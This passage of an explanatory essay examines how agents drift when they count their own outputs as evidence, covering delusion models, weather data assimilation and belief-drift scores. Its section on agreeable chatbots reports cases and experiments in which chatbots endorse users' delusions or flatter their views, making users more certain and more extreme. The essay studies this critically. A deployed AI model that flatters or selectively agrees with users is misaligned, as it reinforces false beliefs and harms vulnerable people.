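Only 3.2 per cent of 972 agents with randomly chosen settings developed full delusions, which the team defined by falsity, certainty and resistance to correction. When the researchers lowered an agent's confidence in its own actions after ten false judgements, to imitate drugs that block dopamine, the rate fell to 0.5 per cent. The simulation shows that ordinary faults can combine to produce a fixed belief even if none of them is extreme. It cannot show that patients make the assumption on which the result depends. Adams and colleagues also note that measures of belief updating in patients are often unrelated to how deluded the patients are, a caveat that applies to every model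 in this section.

### What a loop leaves unexplained

In the *Capgras delusion*, a person believes that an impostor has replaced a close relative. The philosopher Matthew Parrott argued in *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities* (2016) that Bayesian accounts explain how someone weighs the impostor hypothesis against others, but not why they consider it at all, when most people never would. On his view, people with the delusion treat more things as possible, given what they know, than others do, and a theory about weighing evidence cannot describe this difference.

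His objection applies to loops as well. A loop multiplies the odds of a claim, so odds of zero stay at zero. Circular inference might explain why a man who suspects his wife is an impostor becomes certain of it, but not where the suspicion came from. A defender could answer that nobody gives the idea a probability of exactly zero, and that an ascending loop can raise a very small probability. That still does not explain why the loop favors the idea that she is an impostor over the likelier idea that he is ill.

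*Two-factor theorists*, such as Max Coltheart, Robyn Langdon and Martin Davies, argue that a delusion needs two separate faults. In Capgras, a familiar face looks right but no longer produces the usual emotional response, which researchers measure as a change in skin conductance. The missing response suggests that the person is an impostor, and a second fault, in evaluating beliefs, stops the patient from rejecting that idea. Their main evidence comes from patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, who also lack the emotional response to familiar faces but do not think they are seeing impostors. Corlett disputes that these patients rule out a one-fault account.

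Delusions about a single topic are also hard for circular inference to explain. If weak inhibition lets echoes through across the brain, it should distort beliefs about many things, but some people with Capgras delusion reason normally about almost everything except one relative. The theory fits schizophrenia better, since people with schizophrenia often have many delusions and their thinking is more widely disturbed.

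### How far the comparison with machines goes

The comparison between a deluded person and a drifting artificial agent holds best for the arithmetic. Any node, whether a group of neurons or a program, overcounts its own message when it gets that message back, and the same correction works in both cases. The card-playing agent and the language model that guesses where a prize is also make the same formal mistake. Whether patients make these mistakes is a separate question, and the evidence so far comes mostly from how well models fit their answers.

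In other respects, a language model's errors only resemble hallucinations and delusions. When a model invents a reference, people say that it "hallucinates", but it has no sense organs. It may also produce the falsehood in its first sentence, before it has any output to read back. Serval's model, which carried a false count forward, returned to the true number within two lines of an accurate reminder, whereas people with delusions often keep them after hearing the truth for years from everyone they know. Adams and colleagues note that most delusions concern persecution, grandeur, love, jealousy or guilt, and that anxiety seems to help cause the persecutory ones. A ledger that is wrong by ten has no comparable theme or anxiety behind it. An engineer can also delete an agent's notes and start again.

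### Chatbots that agree

A person and a chatbot can also form a feedback loop. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Suppose a woman suspects that a colleague is plotting against her and tells a chatbot. Its only information about the colleague is what she has told it, and it answers that her concerns make sense. If she treats this as an independent opinion, she makes the rain agent's mistake of counting her own belief as new evidence. She becomes surer, describes the plot more confidently, and gets a more confident answer back.

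The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in this way, and clinicians have since described cases. In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Østergaard and others later searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions.

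Such reports can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, but not that the delusion would have been absent or milder without the chatbot. Emerging psychosis may itself cause someone to sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot at night. Clinicians are also more likely to notice and publish striking cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes people who would have been ill anyway.

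Experiments can test whether chatbots cause changes in belief, though those so far have measured ordinary beliefs rather than delusions. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Volunteers who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they trusted that model more. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

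Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths came closest to isolating the loop in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). More than 500 people tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with an AI's help. If the AI picks examples to fit a person's current guess, they will fit whether or not the guess is right, so their likelihood ratio is 1. People still took them as support for the guess. An ordinary chatbot raised confidence and hindered discovery about as much as one told to flatter. People who received examples drawn from the true rule found it about five times as often.

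An agreeable chatbot can have this effect without saying anything false. Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule while a chatbot chose what to tell them. Some became confident of falsehoods even when the chatbot stated only facts, because it selected facts that suited the user's opinion. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them did better, but some still became confident of falsehoods because they could not tell whether a reply reflected the world or their own opinion.

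## Detecting drift and correcting it

For decades, weather centres have used their own forecasts every few hours to help estimate the current state of the atmosphere, and their estimates have not drifted away from the actual weather. They need the forecasts because instruments observe only part of the atmosphere at any time, and a recent forecast is the best guess about the rest. Their methods show how an agent can rely on its forecasts and still find out when they are wrong.

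### One assimilation cycle

Meteorologists call the process *data assimilation*. Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, describe a cycle that repeats every six hours:

1. A computer model forecasts the atmosphere six hours ahead. This forecast is the first guess.
2. When observations arrive, a program works out what each instrument should have read if the first guess were right, and subtracts that from the actual reading. The difference is the *innovation*, or surprise.
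3. The program moves the first guess towards the observations, weighting each correction by the gain.
4. The corrected state, called the *analysis*, becomes the starting point for the next forecast.

Suppose the first guess for a city is 12 °C with a variance of 1, and a thermometer whose noise also has a variance of 1 reads 14 °C. The gain is 1/2, so the analysis is 13 °C. The program also corrects places without a thermometer:

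correction there = covariance / (P + R) × surprise here

P is the variance of the first guess in the city, R is the thermometer's noise variance, and the covariance measures how much errors in the city and a nearby valley vary together. If the covariance is 0.5, the valley's first guess rises by half a degree. The calculation uses the forecast once, as a prior, and the thermometer reading would have been 14 °C whatever the model had predicted.

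### Why the ensemble becomes too narrow

The variances and covariances come from an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. If the forecasts for a place differ widely, the variance there is large. If the forecasts that are warm in the city are also warm in the valley, the covariance between the two places is positive.

Ensembles tend to understate uncertainty. In *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*, Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025) attribute this to faults in the model, too few forecasts, and the nonlinear growth of uncertainty. Their system uses 40 forecasts to represent the uncertainty in about 152,000 numbers. Since all 40 come from the same model, a fault in the model shifts them together and adds nothing to their spread.

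A small ensemble causes trouble even if it is as likely to overstate the variance as to understate it. Suppose the first guess and the instrument both have an error variance of 4, so the variance after the correction should be 2. If the ensemble puts the first guess's variance at 2 half the time and at 6 the other half, the program calculates a corrected variance of 1.33 or 2.4, which averages 1.87. The gain is wrong in both cases, so the actual error variance averages 2.15. The next forecasts therefore start too close together, the next observations get too little weight, and the error compounds. *Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling of strongly disturbed aerodynamic flows* (2020) describes the end point, where the gain is zero and measurements no longer affect the estimate.

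*Variance inflation* counters this by widening the ensemble in every cycle. If three forecasts give 11, 12 and 13 °C, doubling their distance from the mean gives 10, 12 and 14 °C. The mean stays at 12 °C, but the next observation will move it further than it would have without inflation. Another method adds random noise to each forecast, like the process noise in an ordinary filter. According to *Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling*, inflation mainly compensates for a small ensemble, while added noise mainly compensates for faults in the model.

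Toedtli and colleagues instead restore some of the spread that the correction removed:

new spread = spread after + 0.75 × (spread before − spread after)

Spread here means the standard deviation, so a correction that cuts the variance from 4 to 2 cuts the spread from 2 to 1.41. This rule raises it back to 1.85. In one study, combining the rule with a similar one still produced ensembles whose spread was smaller than the actual errors.

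The right amount of inflation depends on the system. Elliott and colleagues tried factors from 1.2 to 2.1 and used 1.9 in most of their experiments, while *Data assimilation for networks of coupled oscillators* (2023) uses 1.001. Elliott and colleagues could pick the factor with the smallest error because they had simulated the observations and knew the true state. A working weather centre cannot do this. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) proposes a method that increases inflation as the filter appears to malfunction more severely. Too much inflation exaggerates the variance of the estimate, which makes the estimate follow the noise in the instruments.

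### What machine-learned models inherit

Most AI weather models learn from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that runs old observations through a fixed forecasting model. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) names ERA5, an hourly reanalysis starting in 1940, as the usual source. Where observations were sparse, much of the reanalysis is an earlier model's forecast, and an AI model trained on it learns that forecast as if it were observed weather.

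Errors in the observations, or in how the reanalysis used them, can also pass to the AI model. ERA5 is too cold in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006, mainly because of certain satellite data. *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2025) found that a model trained on a corrected version tended to forecast a stronger polar vortex than one trained on ERA5. The evidence is weaker for an error in ERA5's morning temperatures over Ethiopia. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) found that forecasts there from the AI model GraphCast had a warm bias at the 98.8th percentile for regions of that size. But other parts of Africa had biases of similar magnitude, and an equally large cold bias would not have been unusual.

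A closer loop forms when a model learns from analyses that it helped to make. Elliott and colleagues tested this with a simple physics model and a machine-learned component that corrects it. They treated ERA5 as the true weather and simulated noisy observations at 500 places, about 11 per cent of the grid. They trained the combined model on three sets of data and compared the errors in its analyses with the errors in analyses from the physics model alone.

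| Training data | Change in temperature error, upper level | Change in temperature error, lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| The true weather | −35.3% | −46.3% |
| Analyses made with the physics model | −17.9% | +2.4% |
| Analyses made with the combined model from the row above | −19.9% | +13.5% |

Retraining the model on its own analyses improved it slightly where it was already accurate and made it worse where it was inaccurate. Near the ground, it worsened most around the poles and over ice. Although the system took in new observations every six hours, surface pressure remained wrong by about 17.5 hectopascals in both self-trained versions, as it had in the physics model. The physics model's smoothed-out mountains bias its pressures in a consistent direction, but the assimilation method assumes that forecasts are unbiased. Elliott and colleagues suspect that retraining would be more useful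 with a method that estimated this bias.

### The innovation test

Every observation gives an agent a chance to check its stated uncertainty. If the forecast's variance P and the noise variance R are right, the square of the surprise should on average equal P + R, so the following ratio should average about 1:

surprise² / (P + R)

After nine false measurements, the filter for the moored boat had a variance of 0.4 and received a reading 10 metres from its forecast. With a noise variance of 4, the ratio is 100/4.4, or about 23. It would have been 12.5 even with the correct variance of 4, so the false measurements are only part of the explanation. A high ratio is good evidence that something is wrong but does not identify the cause. The boat may have slipped its mooring, or the instrument may be faulty.

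Smaller faults show up only in the average ratio. If the true variance is 4 and the filter reports 0.4, its squared surprises average 8 and the ratio averages 1.8. For a sound filter, the average of 50 independent ratios lies between about 0.6 and 1.4 in 95 per cent of cases, so an engineer would need a few dozen readings to be fairly sure the filter is faulty.

A ratio well below 1 is also a warning. While the filter was receiving its own forecast, every surprise was exactly zero. A real instrument's readings almost never match a forecast exactly, let alone nine times in a row, so the test could have detected the loop before it harmed the estimate.

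The ratio can be close to 1 even when the filter is working badly. It uses only the sum of P and R, so a filter that sets them to 0.4 and 7.6 when both should be 4 will have an average ratio of 1 at first, although its gain is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Engineers therefore also check whether the surprises average zero and whether each one helps to predict the next. For example, if a filter with a gain of 1/2 models the boat as stationary while the boat drifts by a metre per step, the ratio averages about 1.2, which is easy to miss, but the readings are on average 2 metres ahead of the forecast.

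The test also cannot check quantities that no instrument measures. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) ran five machine-learned models through assimilation cycles using only surface pressure observations. Four of them became unstable within four weeks. The researchers stabilised GraphCast by filtering small-scale noise out of its corrections, and its first guesses then fitted the pressure readings about as well as a physics model's did. But its errors in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, about 5 kilometres up, were nearly three times as large as the physics model's and were still growing after 60 days. The covariances that should have carried information upwards from the surface had become too weak.

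Toedtli and colleagues had better results with GraphCast. Their system ran stably for a month and needed no more inflation than one with a physics model. They used many kinds of observations, including satellite data, and relied on GraphCast only for the spread of the ensemble. A physics model made the main forecast, and in each cycle the program re-centred the ensemble on the resulting analysis. The experiment shows that GraphCast can track uncertainty around a sound estimate, but not that it could keep the estimate sound by itself.

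### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

For yes-or-no questions, an agent can compare its probabilities with what happened. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the two, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

If it rains on 60 per cent of days, the rain agent's original forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.24. After three rounds of updating on its own forecasts, it forecasts 96 per cent and scores 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50 per cent. A short record is enough to expose an error this large. If the forecast of 96 per cent were right, the chance of four or more dry days in ten would be less than 1 in 2,000. But it takes several hundred days to distinguish a forecast of 65 per cent from a true frequency of 60 per cent.

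Forecasts can score well on average while losing detail. In Elliott and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on their own system's analyses made more accurate forecasts beyond one to three days than the model trained on the true weather, partly because their forecasts varied less from place to place. Smooth forecasts avoid large misses, but they are less useful to a forecaster who needs to know how extreme the weather might get. Forecasts also can't be scored until the outcome is known, and questions about values may never have an outcome.

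### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues designed their Martingale Score for such questions, since it needs no answers. The score is the slope M of the line they fitted, which is zero for a Bayesian:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 90 per cent will on average rise by 8 points more per step, or fall by 8 points less, than one that starts at 10 per cent.

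He and colleagues tested six language models with three different instructions and three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on academic papers, and 0.103 for opinions from an internet forum where people invite others to change their minds. Telling the models to be critical of their own views made almost no difference. Having two copies of a model debate helped more. In debates about forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none was clearly different from zero.

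On forecasting questions answered with step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 to one above 0.25. He et al. acknowledge that they did not establish this link for paper acceptance decisions, which they suggest are too noisy a standard.

The belief scores call for some caution because the second model, which supplied the probabilities, was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The scores therefore partly measure how the text affected a reader. Other judges, including two people, broadly agreed with the model (correlations between 0.72 and 0.88), but people can also be swayed by a one-sided argument.

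A more basic limit is that an agent can score zero and still drift. The agent that samples imagined days, like the Pólya urn, has an expected change of zero whatever its starting belief. A regression over thousands of such agents would show no slope, although each typically ends about 15 points from where it started. The agent also passes Augenblick and Rabin's test of belief movement, as any martingale does. Both tests are also passed by an agent that never changes its mind.

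### What no internal test can do

Two agents could have the same model, memory and sequence of random numbers but live in different climates, one where it rains on 60 per cent of days and one where it rains on 30 per cent. If neither observes the weather, they imagine the same days and reach the same belief, which is right for at most one of them. Any test that uses only their beliefs, reasoning and imagined data must give the same result for both, so that result has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two climates.

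Any internal test, however elaborate, can detect contradictions or predictable changes of mind, because those are faults in the beliefs themselves, but it cannot show whether consistent beliefs fit the world.

In practice, most checks fall between internal and external. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's conclusions are wrong, and a check gives the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent of the agent's, 1.2 per cent of the conclusions that pass are wrong. If the check shares half of the agent's errors and always approves those, the figure is 6.4 per cent. If it shares all of them, it approves every wrong conclusion. Because it also rejects some correct ones, slightly more than 10 per cent of the conclusions that pass are wrong.

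To detect drift, an agent needs at least one observation that can contradict its forecasts. A filter that discards every reading far from the agent's forecast removes that check, even if the instrument works perfectly. The standard of comparison can cause the same problem. Toedtli and colleagues judged their forecasts against analyses from the American weather service, which themselves contain a model's forecasts, so a fault common to both would not count as an error. Weather stations have faults too. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) mentions biases from poor siting and ageing sensors. But an imperfect instrument is still a useful check if its faults are independent of the agent's beliefs.

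An internal test can show whether an observation would still have any effect. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) proposes periodically giving a learning system the same set of corrections and measuring how much they change it. For the boat, a practice reading would have shown how far the nine false measurements had reduced the gain. The paper's evidence is slight. In a small simulation, the benefit of a correction fell by 12 per cent after further training, from 0.0050 to 0.0044, but results typically varied by more than 0.003.

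### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Source tagging | The agent counts its own forecast as new evidence | The original observations are false or missing |
| Outside data | Nothing pulls a drifting belief back | The agent gives new data too little weight |
| Inflated uncertainty | The agent gives new data too little weight | Every forecast is wrong in the same direction |
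| Discarded history | Old errors keep influencing the belief | The new entries are self-generated too |
| Sampling avoided options | The belief keeps the agent away from contrary evidence | The agent misreads what it finds |

Source tagging takes little work for a single filter but a lot for an agent that copies and summarises its notes, since every copy has to keep the tag. Tagging can also be overly cautious. If software tags independent readings as possibly correlated, covariance intersection loses the precision they would have added.

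Outside data takes resources to collect, and the returns diminish, because halving the typical error takes four times as many independent observations. Tags that distinguish observations from forecasts let the agent learn more from the same data, as they would have in the weather diary, because it can then give each real observation its full weight.

Inflating the variance makes the estimate noisier when the model is already right. If the boat never moves, a filter without inflation has a typical error of 0.2 metres after a hundred readings. Multiplying the variance by 1.9 in every cycle keeps the gain at 0.47 and the typical error at 1.1 metres, however many readings arrive.

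Discarding history has a similar drawback, since inflation also forgets past data, though gradually. A filter that keeps only its last 20 readings has a typical error of 0.45 metres for the still boat. The greater danger is that an agent may replace real observations with its own output, which is how model collapse happens. It is safer to discard conclusions and keep the observations behind them, if the agent can tell them apart.

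The diner who abandons restaurants after one bad meal needs to sample avoided options, whereas weather centres hardly need to, because satellites and balloons measure the weather whatever the forecast. Of every 100 restaurants the diner abandons, 25 are good. Eating three more meals at each of the 100 and going back to those that serve at least two good ones would recover about 21 of the 25. This would take 300 meals, about 188 of them bad, and the diner would also return to about 12 bad restaurants, which further visits would expose. That may be worth it for someone who will eat in the town for years, but not for a visitor. Where one bad result could be fatal, as with the unsafe bridge, the agent needs an indirect observation instead, such as an engineer's load test.
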